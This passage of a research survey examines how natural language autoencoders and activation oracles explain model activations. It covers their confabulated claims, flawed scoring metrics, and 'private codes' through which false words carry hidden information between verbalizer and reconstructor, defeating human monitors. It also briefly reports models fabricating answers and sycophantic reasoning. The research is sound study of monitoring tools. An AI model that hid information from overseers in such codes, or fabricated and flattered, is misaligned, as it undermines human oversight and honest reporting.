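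These rates look worse than those for Claude Opus 4.6, but part of the difference may come from the counting. NLA explanations are full of predictions about the next words, such as "expecting another genre". If a judge treats a prediction as a claim, the source text can rarely support it, since the text stops where the prediction begins. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by having the judge separate claims about the text from claims about its continuation and from claims that nobody can check. Their accuracy score uses only the first group:

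claim accuracy = correct claims about the text / all claims about the text that the judge could grade

The false rate rises again when the count includes only specific claims. A LessWrong user trained an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B and reports in *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* that a judge found about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations unsupported. The most comparable figures for Opus 4.6 are 72% for entities and 76% for details. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the NLAs, but they all suggest that the NLAs' specific claims are unreliable.

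### Vague answers

Like CHAIR, a false-claim rate doesn't penalize saying little. "The model is working through a problem" is true of almost any mathematical reasoning, so it would almost never count as a false claim, but readers learn little from it.

Activation oracles give many answers of this kind. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes tests of the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for the Qwen3 models. The researchers questioned an oracle at 77 points in 33 transcripts of the target model working on problems in geometry, physics, logic and other fields. A Claude Opus judge rated 38 of the answers (49.4%) as vague or generic. When the researchers pushed for something more specific, the oracles often made it up. In one test, the researchers asked an oracle for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written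 it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, and 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including those with correct answers of 138 and −8,369.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found the oracles' hallucinations harder to recognize than those of NLAs. An oracle can build a plausible story around the question it is asked, while an NLA gets only the activation. When asked about a transcript on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle replied with a theory about why a certain brand name is memorable.

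Efforts to reduce false claims can also increase vagueness. Bazzani and Mossing penalized an NLA for false claims throughout its training. It made fewer of them, but apparently because its explanations became vaguer and more hedged rather than better informed. One of their texts announces a university Korean language program's event, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary NLA connected the event with both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalized one described an "academic event or presentation announcement", "likely university setting". The second description is more accurate, but it omits nearly everything that would distinguish this event from similar ones, and a false-claim rate alone would not measure that loss.

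### Two scores in AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, score hallucination and vagueness separately. Their test suite, AObench, has eleven parts. The hallucination score averages four of them:

- Not Obviously Wrong: does the oracle invent specific details about the target model's reasoning that the context doesn't support?
- Identify Problem Domain: how often does the oracle get the subject completely wrong, for instance by talking about hen houses when the problem is about ice cubes?
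- Detect Missing Info: can the oracle tell that a puzzle lacks a necessary fact, even though the target model hasn't noticed?
- Predict Hidden Number: can the oracle recover the numbers in an equation from the activations?

The vagueness score comes from a fifth part, in which a judge rates whether the answer is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to prove wrong. Higher is better on both scores, despite their names.

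The hallucination score is broader than a false-claim rate, because only its first two parts test directly for invented content. An oracle can fail to spot a missing fact without stating anything false. Bauer and colleagues improved their oracle in several steps, raising its hallucination score from 68.8% to 84.6%. This is progress on the four tasks, but it doesn't mean that false answers fell from 31% to 15%.

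The vagueness score improved from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is the level expected by chance. Much of that gain came from a new set of training questions, which made the answers more specific. These questions at first made the hallucination score worse. Bauer and colleagues think this is because a specific answer gives the judge more to mark as wrong. Their later changes improved both scores, so making answers more specific doesn't always conflict with reducing hallucination. But either score alone would have been misleading about the effect of the new questions.

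Comparisons between oracles also need to use the same number of activations, since otherwise one oracle could look more truthful than another only because it received more of them. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations they supplied. On a test of why the target model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given fifty.

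### Gist, details and names

Zhao and colleagues instead measure coverage by what a reader could learn from the explanation. Their explainer, AVPO, tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation. A second model, the interpreter, reads only the reconstruction and answers one question about the gist and one about a detail. A judge then scores each answer from 0 to 4 against the source text, and Zhao and colleagues divide the score by 4. Other explainers answer the questions themselves, and the judge grades those answers the same way.

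The third measure needs no judge. A program extracts the proper nouns and numbers, called anchors, from the source text and from the reconstruction. If A is the set of anchors in the text and B the set in the reconstruction,

Anchor F1 = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count the words in a set and A ∩ B holds the words that appear in both. The score drops when the reconstruction omits a name and also when it adds one that isn't in the text.

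Their example about the Directors Guild of America Awards can show how these measures differ from a CHAIR-like one. A shortened version of the text contains four facts: the event was the Directors Guild of America Awards, it was the 54th, it took place on March 9, 2002, and Carl Reiner hosted it. If "54th" counts as a number, the text has ten anchors: 54th, Directors, Guild, America, Awards, March, 9, 2002, Carl and Reiner. The false-claim rate below is the fraction of the explanation's claims that are false, and coverage is the fraction of the text's four facts that the explanation states correctly.

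| Explanation | False-claim rate | Coverage | Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An award ceremony was held. | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 |
| The 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place on March 10, 2001, with Steve Martin as host. | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0.60 |
| The 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place. | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0.67 |

The vague first explanation has the same false-claim rate as the third, which is much more useful. The second has the same coverage as the third but gets the date and host wrong. The two columns together show that the third is the best.

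Anchor F1 crudely combines the two concerns in one number. The second explanation has ten anchors, six of which match, so it scores 2 · 6 / 20 = 0.60. The third has only five, all of which match, so it scores 2 · 5 / 15 = 0.67. Leaving out two falsehoods raises the score by only 0.07. One of the second explanation's matches is "March", which earns credit even though the date is wrong. An explanation that had Carl Reiner winning an award instead of hosting the ceremony could still get the maximum score of 1, because the program compares words, not the meaning of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe anchor F1 as a measure of word recovery, not factual correctness.

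The detail score misses false claims in a different way. For this text, the question is which number the event was in its series. Both the second and third explanations lead to the correct answer, "54th", and get full marks, so the invented host isn't penalized. If the question had been about the host, both would have scored zero, because the judge's instructions give no points for a wrong name, a vague answer or a refusal. A low detail score therefore shows that the reader couldn't recover a fact, but not whether the explainer left it out or replaced it with something false. The scoring also favors guessing, because a wrong guess scores no lower than leaving the detail out.

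Zhao and colleagues make the distinction in a separate test with 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. They asked each explainer for the patient's name and counted correct and fabricated names separately. Three explainers trained to answer questions got the name right for 1% to 9% of patients and made one up for 87% to 99%. The AVPO explainer got the name right for 3% and made one up for 10%, so it gave no name for most patients. Judged by accuracy alone, all of them would look about equally bad at names, but a user would have good reason to prefer the AVPO explainer because it made up far fewer.

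### Oracles that default to "No"

Yes-or-no questions avoid the need to split text into claims, but they are subject to the same answer bias that made POPE hard to interpret. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question.

In one of their tests, the oracle judges whether the target model's reasoning is sycophantic, meaning that it favors what the user wants to hear. The original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. But a model assigns scores to both "Yes" and "No" before it writes either, and the difference between those scores separated sycophantic reasoning from the rest quite well, with an AUC of 0.83. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1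 for a perfect ranking.

A small invented example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose an oracle gives these probabilities of "Yes" for four transcripts:

| Transcript | Sycophantic? | Probability of "Yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.40 | No |
| B | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| C | No | 0.35 | No |
| D | No | 0.10 | No |

All four probabilities are below one half, so the oracle always answers "No" and is right twice, for an accuracy of 50%. The sycophantic transcript has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairings with an ordinary one (A over C, A over D and B over D), so the AUC is 0.75.

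Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for such questions, partly because it depends less on the wording. Asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" could change accuracy by 20 points. They attribute the near-chance results in the earlier tests of released oracles largely to the bias toward "No". That probably isn't the full explanation, because the AUC in the earlier sycophancy test was only 0.60, but that test had too few prompts (20) to settle the matter.

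A good AUC shows that the oracle's scores carry information about sycophancy, but a user who asks about a single transcript still gets a "No". To use the scores, they would need a better cutoff than one half, and choosing one requires a set of transcripts whose correct answers they already know. Such a set often doesn't exist for the questions people most want to ask.

### Errors by the judge

Judge models fill the role that human annotators had in MSCOCO, and they make mistakes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their Haiku judge generally reliable but say that it sometimes miscategorizes claims. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a judge to tell good oracle answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria, and they advise checking vagueness ratings by hand.

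How much this matters depends on how common false claims are. Suppose the true share of false claims is p, and the judge gets a fraction e of both true and false claims wrong. The measured share is then

measured = p · (1 − e) + (1 − p) · e

With e at 10%, a true rate of 80% comes out as 74%, a small change, but a true rate of 5% comes out as 14%, nearly three times the true value. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high rates for today's NLAs, but they could make a much better explainer look far worse than it is. For the same reason, label errors in POPE became more important as captioning models improved.

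The formula assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions, which may not be true. A false claim that fits the topic is easier to accept than a random one, and most false claims in NLA explanations do fit the topic. Requiring a quotation, as *Understanding Confabulation* does, should help the judge reject such claims, because it can't approve a claim without pointing to a passage. But the judge can still overlook the relevant passage and call a true claim unsupported.

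Zhao and colleagues compared five judge models on 2,000 answers. The rankings from the three strongest agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.88. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on which of the three they used, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, since models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

### Claims about the model itself

Even a perfect judge with the source text could check only claims about that text. Bazzani and Mossing test some claims about the target model by creating situations where they know what the model did. In one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B has to look up a fact or a citation, but the information it needs is missing. They kept the cases in which the model made up an answer without admitting it, and took activations from the made-up part. A judge then looked in the NLA's explanations for signs of fabrication,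 such as the phrase "mock license records". On transcripts without any fabrication, the judge found such signs only about 1% of the time, so when an explanation points to fabrication in these tasks, it is seldom a false alarm. Such signs don't establish that the model "knew" it was making something up, since a word like "mock" could also reflect text that merely resembles placeholder data.

Another test concerns why the model gave a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B gets 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. The square misled the model if it picks that option but answers correctly when the square is gone, and made no difference if it gives the same wrong answer either way. The judge has to tell the two cases apart from the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square. It can't do so from the source text,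 because the answer depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt. NLAs got better at the test during the first 100 training steps but not during the remaining 400, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method improved the results further. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

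## Why a good reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true

The NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B rebuilds activations well, yet more than nine in ten of the claims in its explanations lack support in the source text. This can happen because the training loss measures only how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the explanation is true. If two explanations lead the reconstructor to the same vector, they earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false.

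### What the loss rewards

A verbalizer might recognize award ceremonies, such as the Directors Guild ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted, but guess the host. "Steve Martin" would then appear in explanations of ceremonies with many different hosts. The reconstructor is trained by regression, so its best output for an explanation is the average of all the activations that receive that explanation. In this case the average is the same whichever name appears, so the reconstructor learns to ignore the name. The verbalizer then gets no extra reward for naming the right host, and the error can persist.

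Now suppose the verbalizer writes "Steve Martin" whenever the host was Carl Reiner, and only then. Each claim is false, but the reconstructor can learn that "Steve Martin" goes with Reiner's activations. The false name then improves the reconstruction as much as the true one would.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* derives the general rule. Because h and ĥ both have length one, ‖h − ĥ‖² equals 2 − 2h·ĥ. If m(z) is the average of all the activations that receive explanation z, the best possible reconstructor points ĥ in the direction of m(z), and

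lowest average loss for z = 2 − 2‖m(z)‖

The explanation affects this loss only through that average, so true information does not always lower the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. With no explanation, the average is zero and the loss is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the options to left and right rules out half of them, but the remaining two cancel out, so the average is still zero and the loss is still 2. Narrowing the options to right and up also rules out half of them, but gives an average of length 0.71 and a loss of 0.59. Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly, but the example shows that an explanation can be more informative without lowering the loss.

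### Captions and listeners

Training captioners on CIDEr, which rewards overall similarity to human-written captions, had a related drawback. An NLA's loss does not even compare the explanation with human-written ones.

A closer comparison is a captioner that trains with a listener, a second model that gets the caption and has to pick the right image out of several. Research on communication between artificial agents calls this a referential game. Suppose the photo of the woman on the phone is in a lineup with photos of kitchens, beaches and dogs. A caption that puts her on a bench still leads the listener to the right photo, so the captioner isn't penalized for inventing the bench. It would be penalized if another photo in the lineup showed a similar woman who really was sitting on a bench. As Denamganaï explains, the distinctions a message has to carry depend on the wrong options, called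 distractors. A coarse message is enough when the distractors are random, but not when they differ from the right image in one detail, which the message then has to get right.

In a different version of the game, the listener has to rebuild the speaker's input instead of picking it from a set of candidates. Denamganaï points out that NLA training is a game of this kind. It has no distractors, so an explanation never has to rule anything out. Adding distractors wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a speaker and listener that train together can develop any convention that works, including one in which "bench" means that there is no bench.

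### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the rebuilt activation depends on individual claims. The test begins with a score for the whole explanation:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, and the floor is its average value when the reconstruction is compared with the wrong activation. A score of 0 is therefore chance level and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A judge model then changes one claim in the explanation, such as a name or a date, and leaves everything else alone. The reconstructor processes the edited text, and the effect of the claim c is

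drop(c) = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with c changed)

If the drop exceeds a chosen threshold, c is a reconstruction-dependent claim. Dingeto calls such claims "grounded", but the test doesn't check whether they are true.

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84 on ordinary web text. Dingeto tested 1,517 of its specific claims and found that very few of them mattered:

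| Smallest drop that counts | Reconstruction-dependent claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The result depends heavily on the judge model editing only the intended claim. The judge used for the table did so in 99.3% of its edits. Another judge that Dingeto tried often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of reconstruction-dependent claims look about seven times as high.

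The true share is probably higher than 2%, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by the score. The ranking recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim-flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1 divided by 0.28). This estimate is only a rough guide because the two tests differ so much, but even if the true share were several times the measured one, most specific claims would have no noticeable effect.

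So what produces the high score? Dingeto altered whole explanations in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstruction depends heavily on the content words as a group, but changing any one specific claim usually makes no difference, as you would expect if the reconstructor works mainly from the gist. A dozen words about a film awards ceremony establish the topic even if one of them names the wrong host. Dingeto's probes also suggest that many of the missing details were never in the activation, in which case no verbalizer could have reported them.

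Another of Dingeto's controls shows even more plainly that the score doesn't measure truth. When the reconstructor received the opening of the source text instead of an explanation, the score was only 0.27, about a third of what explanations full of false claims scored. Yet no description of a text could be more accurate than the text itself. Dingeto attributes part of the gap to the reconstructor having trained on explanations, not on raw text.

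### False words as a private code

Most false claims in the released NLA's explanations seem not to help reconstruction. In a simpler setting, Dingeto found false claims that did help, such as "Steve Martin" standing for Carl Reiner.

The experiment used small language models trained from scratch on made-up stories. Each story follows a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The researcher takes the activation after the first three have appeared but before the last two, so the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending. Because the template fixes every fact, no judge is needed to decide what is true. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She later juggles and finds a bead. This is how the NLA's explanation compares:

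| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (still to come) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (still to come) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The explanation scored 0.94, even though four of its five claims are false. Three of the false claims mattered to the score, while the only true one hardly did. The word that mattered most was "paint", which filled a slot the activation held no information about. That slot must have carried some other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

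All five runs with standard training developed such codes. In the affected slots, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

To test whether other models could use these words, Dingeto scored the same explanations with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of reconstruction-dependent claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The true claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. The false words therefore had a meaning that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor shared, which is why Dingeto calls them private codes.

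Dingeto cites a similar case in an image model, CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another and back. Its training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the original picture, and it learned to hide information about the original in the translated picture.

Larger models can also reconstruct activations from mostly false text, as Zhang and Turner (2026) showed in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the texts used for the initial supervised stage. The first started from Claude's normal summaries, and the second from statements that Claude was told to make related to the source text but false. After the supervised stage, the second NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the first. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had narrowed to 0.68 compared with 0.70, although a judge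 model rated only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims as plausible. The first NLA's rate was also low, having dropped from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

This doesn't prove that the second NLA had a private code. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the source text correctly, and that word matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation at that position. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, the part about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few true words may have been enough for a good reconstruction. Zhang and Turner also raise the possibility that the false statements varied with the source text in a pattern the reconstructor could learn. Either way, explanations that are almost entirely false can reach an FVE near 0.7.

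Reinforcement learning did remove one kind of false statement. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every training summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it used up part of a 150-token limit. Training would presumably also have removed a true sentence that never varied.

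### Identification and discrimination

People who use an NLA to monitor a model need to know which of several possible accounts of an activation is true. Denamganaï tested whether explanations help with this, again using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. As the listener, the reconstructor turns each candidate account into a vector, and the test selects the account whose vector is closest to the real activation. This should be easier than a human monitor's task, since the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the activation itself.

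The first test compared the verbalizer's explanation of an activation with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the activation's own explanation did better in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï calls this identification, meaning that the explanation shows which activation it belongs to.

In the second test, the rivals were copies of the same explanation in which another model had changed one claim. In one case, the explanation described a user's question as being about trademark compliance, and the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï calls the ability this test measures discrimination. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is not clearly above the 50% expected by chance. Rivals with two or four changed claims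 were about as hard to reject, and the original's win rate was between 56% and 64% across all three versions.

The geometry helps explain the difference. The rebuilt activation typically misses the real one by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is a good approximation here, the new error is about

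√(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees

or 0.06 degrees more than before. That matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much, and an explanation of a different activation added 23.86 degrees. By this measure, a true account in other words looks worse than a false account in nearly the same words.

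There may still be a weak preference for the original claims. Denamganaï also made six kinds of mechanical edits, which replaced a word without deliberately making a claim false, and the original beat these only 48% to 51% of the time. It beat the false claims 60.2% of the time, which is higher than all six rates, although the intervals overlap.

The experiment could make discrimination look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's explanation is true and that only the edit makes it false. This NLA makes many false claims, so some edits must have replaced one falsehood with another, and in those cases even a perfect test for truth would not favor the original. A fair test would use only claims that the conversation supports. The claim-flip audit avoids this problem because it measures only whether a change affects the reconstruction, and it also found that most individual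 claims have little effect.

Perfect identification is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rough summary is enough to distinguish a conversation about trademarks from 39 unrelated ones. Denamganaï cites an earlier result by Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like the NLA. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, and he took this mostly as a sign that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good.

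### Whether released NLAs use private codes

Denamganaï expected to find a private code but didn't. When an outside model reworded explanations without changing their meaning, the typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% of the way toward the one rebuilt from a different explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report similar results for their Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing an explanation, reordering its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

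This is consistent with Dingeto, whose paraphrase test on the released NLA also left most of the score intact. Dingeto's clearest private codes came from the small story models. A similar pattern appeared in an NLA that Dingeto trained for Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words this NLA produced, but only 6% of them were true. Released NLAs begin as pretrained language models, in which "market" already has its usual meaning, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its original style. Both probably discourage private codes, though the Pythia result suggests they may not always prevent them. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the supervised stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. They think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code even in their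 current setup.

However, a paraphrase test can only detect codes that depend on exact wording. If "market" stands for the forest, a paraphrase that puts Mia "in a marketplace" instead of "at the market" keeps the false claim, and the code may well survive. Replacing the reconstructor, as Dingeto did in the story experiment, is a better test for this kind of code. The nearest equivalent for full-size NLAs is an experiment by Audrey Anurin, cited by Denamganaï, that gave one model's reconstructor explanations written for another model. The explanations remained usable, but the switch caused a loss equal to about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss could be due to private conventions, and some to real differences between the two models' activations.

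The claim-flip audit gives another reason to doubt that such codes are important in the released NLA. If changing a specific claim seldom affects the reconstruction, individual false names and numbers can't contribute much to it. A code spread across many words would be harder to rule out. Denamganaï also found that 5% of the rewrites moved the rebuilt activation more than a quarter of the way toward the one rebuilt from another explanation, and nothing in the text indicated which rewrites would do this.

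### The case for reconstruction as a guide to truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that reconstruction favors true claims to some extent. They deleted claims from explanations one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences held on average but were unreliable for single explanations, so the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims.

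The averages don't necessarily show that the reconstructor responds to whether a claim is true. In these NLAs, claims about the theme are true far more often than claims about details, and Dingeto's results suggest that the reconstructor mostly uses the theme. True claims would then matter more on average even if the reconstructor treated true and false details alike. Comparing true and false claims of equal specificity would help settle this.

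Šekrst and Geld argue that if the score measured truth, it would penalize a false claim equally whether or not the claim was close to the topic. Instead, false claims seem to score better the closer they are to the topic. The invented "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is false, but it helps rebuild the activation because it refers to the right dynasty and the right kind of document. True claims score best under this rule only because an accurate description is the closest to the text.

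Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also show that explanations become more informative during training. In five settings where they knew what information the activation should contain, scores improved as the FVE rose, though sometimes only a little. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers concede that false claims did not become rarer, though one might expect them to if true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones.

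*Understanding Confabulation* found that informativeness and false content can increase together. To measure informativeness, it used pairs of similar texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. A judge model picked who lent the book, using the explanation of either the right text or the other one. An explanation that mentions only a loan scores zero, because it doesn't favor either answer. The scores roughly doubled during training on three open models, so the explanations were conveying more than the topic. Over the same period, an index that combines false claims with writing defects rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. A rising FVE therefore isn't evidence that false claims are going away. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims, because any two quantities that rise during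 training will be correlated.

Explanations don't always keep getting more informative during training either. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLA training runs for Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind the answer to a math problem, while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so training gradually replaces it with information that contributes more.

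### Claims about what an activation does

All these tests concern claims about the source text. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is an even weaker guide to claims about the role an activation plays in the model. They distinguish information sufficient to pick out an activation from a faithful account of what that activation does.

Their example is an explanation in two parts. The first identifies the activation by linking it to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second is a claim about its purpose, that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part gives the reconstructor all it needs, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class won't change the score either, provided the new words don't move the rebuilt vector. If they do move it, the score changes according to where the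 vector ends up, whether or not the claim is true.

The example is a thought experiment, and the claim-deletion test can't confirm or refute it because it covered only claims about the text. But the argument doesn't depend on how often such cases occur. To find out whether an activation makes the model soften bad news, someone has to change the activation and see whether the model's answers become blunter, and the reconstruction score is computed without doing this.

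Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run experiments of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then shifted the model's activation in the direction from the rabbit vector to the mouse vector. About half the time, the model ended the line with a mouse-related rhyme instead. This is good evidence that the reconstructor maps "rabbit" and "mouse" to roughly their ordinary meanings, and it counts against a private code for those words.

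Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the evidence came from the model's changed behavior, not from the reconstruction score. They are also cautious about what such experiments show. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering the model with that edit made it give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

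## How the decoder's language prior fills in what it does not see

NLAs and captioning models both use a decoder that has learned from a huge amount of text which words usually go together. When the vectors leave a detail open, this language prior supplies a likely one, so even false details tend to fit the topic. The reconstruction loss puts little pressure on individual details, which helps explain why false claims survive an NLA's training, but not why the decoder writes them in the first place. Captioning models train on a different loss and write false details too.

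### A kitchen with a toaster

When a captioning model picks its next word, two things matter: how likely the word is after the text so far, and how well it fits the image. If t is the text so far, v the image vectors and w a candidate word, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | t, v) ∝ P(w | t) · P(v | w, t)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the language prior. The second is the evidence from the image, or how probable these vectors would be if w were the right word. The network doesn't carry out this multiplication as a separate step, but training it to predict words from text and images together pushes its probabilities toward the product.

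Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, use the example of a photo of a kitchen that has a toaster. The caption so far is "The image depicts a kitchen with an oven, a", and the model's favorite next word is "fridge". To see how this can happen, suppose that "fridge" and "toaster" are the only candidates, that the photo shows no fridge, and that "fridge" follows such an opening nine times as often as "toaster" does. If the vectors fit "toaster" three times as well, the odds of "fridge" are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how much evidence it takes to overcome a strong prior:

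| How much better the vectors fit "toaster" | Probability of "fridge" | Probability of "toaster" | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 90% | 10% | fridge |
| 3 times | 75% | 25% | fridge |
| 30 times | 23% | 77% | toaster |

With a factor of 3, the evidence favors the right answer, but the caption is still wrong. The guess can still be reasonable, because if both factors were accurate, "fridge" would be right for three out of four such photos. But the caption doesn't include the odds, and a decoder that always picks the likelier word mentions the fridge as confidently as the oven. Once the fridge is in the text, the model may go on to describe the magnets on its door.

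If the vectors contain no evidence about a question, the answer depends only on the decoder's prior and will be the same for every input. A simple test for guessing is therefore to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

### How captions lose touch with the image

Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the prior's influence in captioners' errors. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They checked how well each model's predictions matched the hallucinated objects. Captioners that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image model, while those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the language model. This fits the calculation, since better use of the image leaves fewer gaps for the prior to fill.

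The two sources of error overlap, however. Fridges and ovens appear together in photos as well as in sentences, so an image model could also learn to predict a fridge from the look of a kitchen. POPE's adversarial questions ask about absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the photo, so the drop in accuracy on these questions could come from either source.

Favero and colleagues measured the image's influence more directly. They had LLaVA predict each next word twice, with the image and without it, and compared the two sets of probabilities using the Hellinger distance:

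H(p, q) = √(½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of word i with and without the image. The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if no word has a probability above 0 in both cases. In the kitchen example, it is 0.14 when the vectors fit "toaster" three times as well and 0.52 when they fit it thirty times as well. In LLaVA's captions of MSCOCO photos, the average distance fell as the text grew. Hallucinated objects were rare near the start and became more common later.

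Some of this decline is harmless. A model can complete "Peanut bu" without the image. Once a caption has mentioned a chef, "kitchen" is likely even without the photo, because the text already contains information that came from it. Favero and colleagues also report the number of hallucinated objects at each position, not their share of all the objects mentioned there. Captions probably start with the most obvious objects too, so the later ones may be harder to identify. The results show that hallucination increases as reliance on the image weakens, but not that one causes the other. M3ID, the team's decoding method for amplifying the image's influence, reduced hallucination, which is better evidence for a causal link.

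Newer language models can guess so well that people easily overestimate how much a system gets from its images. In 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored high on MMMU-Pro without seeing the images.

### Same answer, different activations

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes an arithmetic test in which 10 and 12 came up in the oracle's answers to every problem, so the answers seem to come almost entirely from the prior. The researchers had turned off Qwen3-32B's written reasoning, so the model had to work out each result internally. The oracle repeated itself whether it was given activations from the whole prompt or from only the few formatting tokens just before the reply.

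The calculation predicts this result when the vectors add nothing to the prior. The vectors may still have made the correct number more probable without making it the top answer, as happens with the toaster when the evidence favors it by a factor of 3. The researchers didn't check for this. Sampling several answers and trusting the ones that agree wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the oracle's wrong answers agree with each other.

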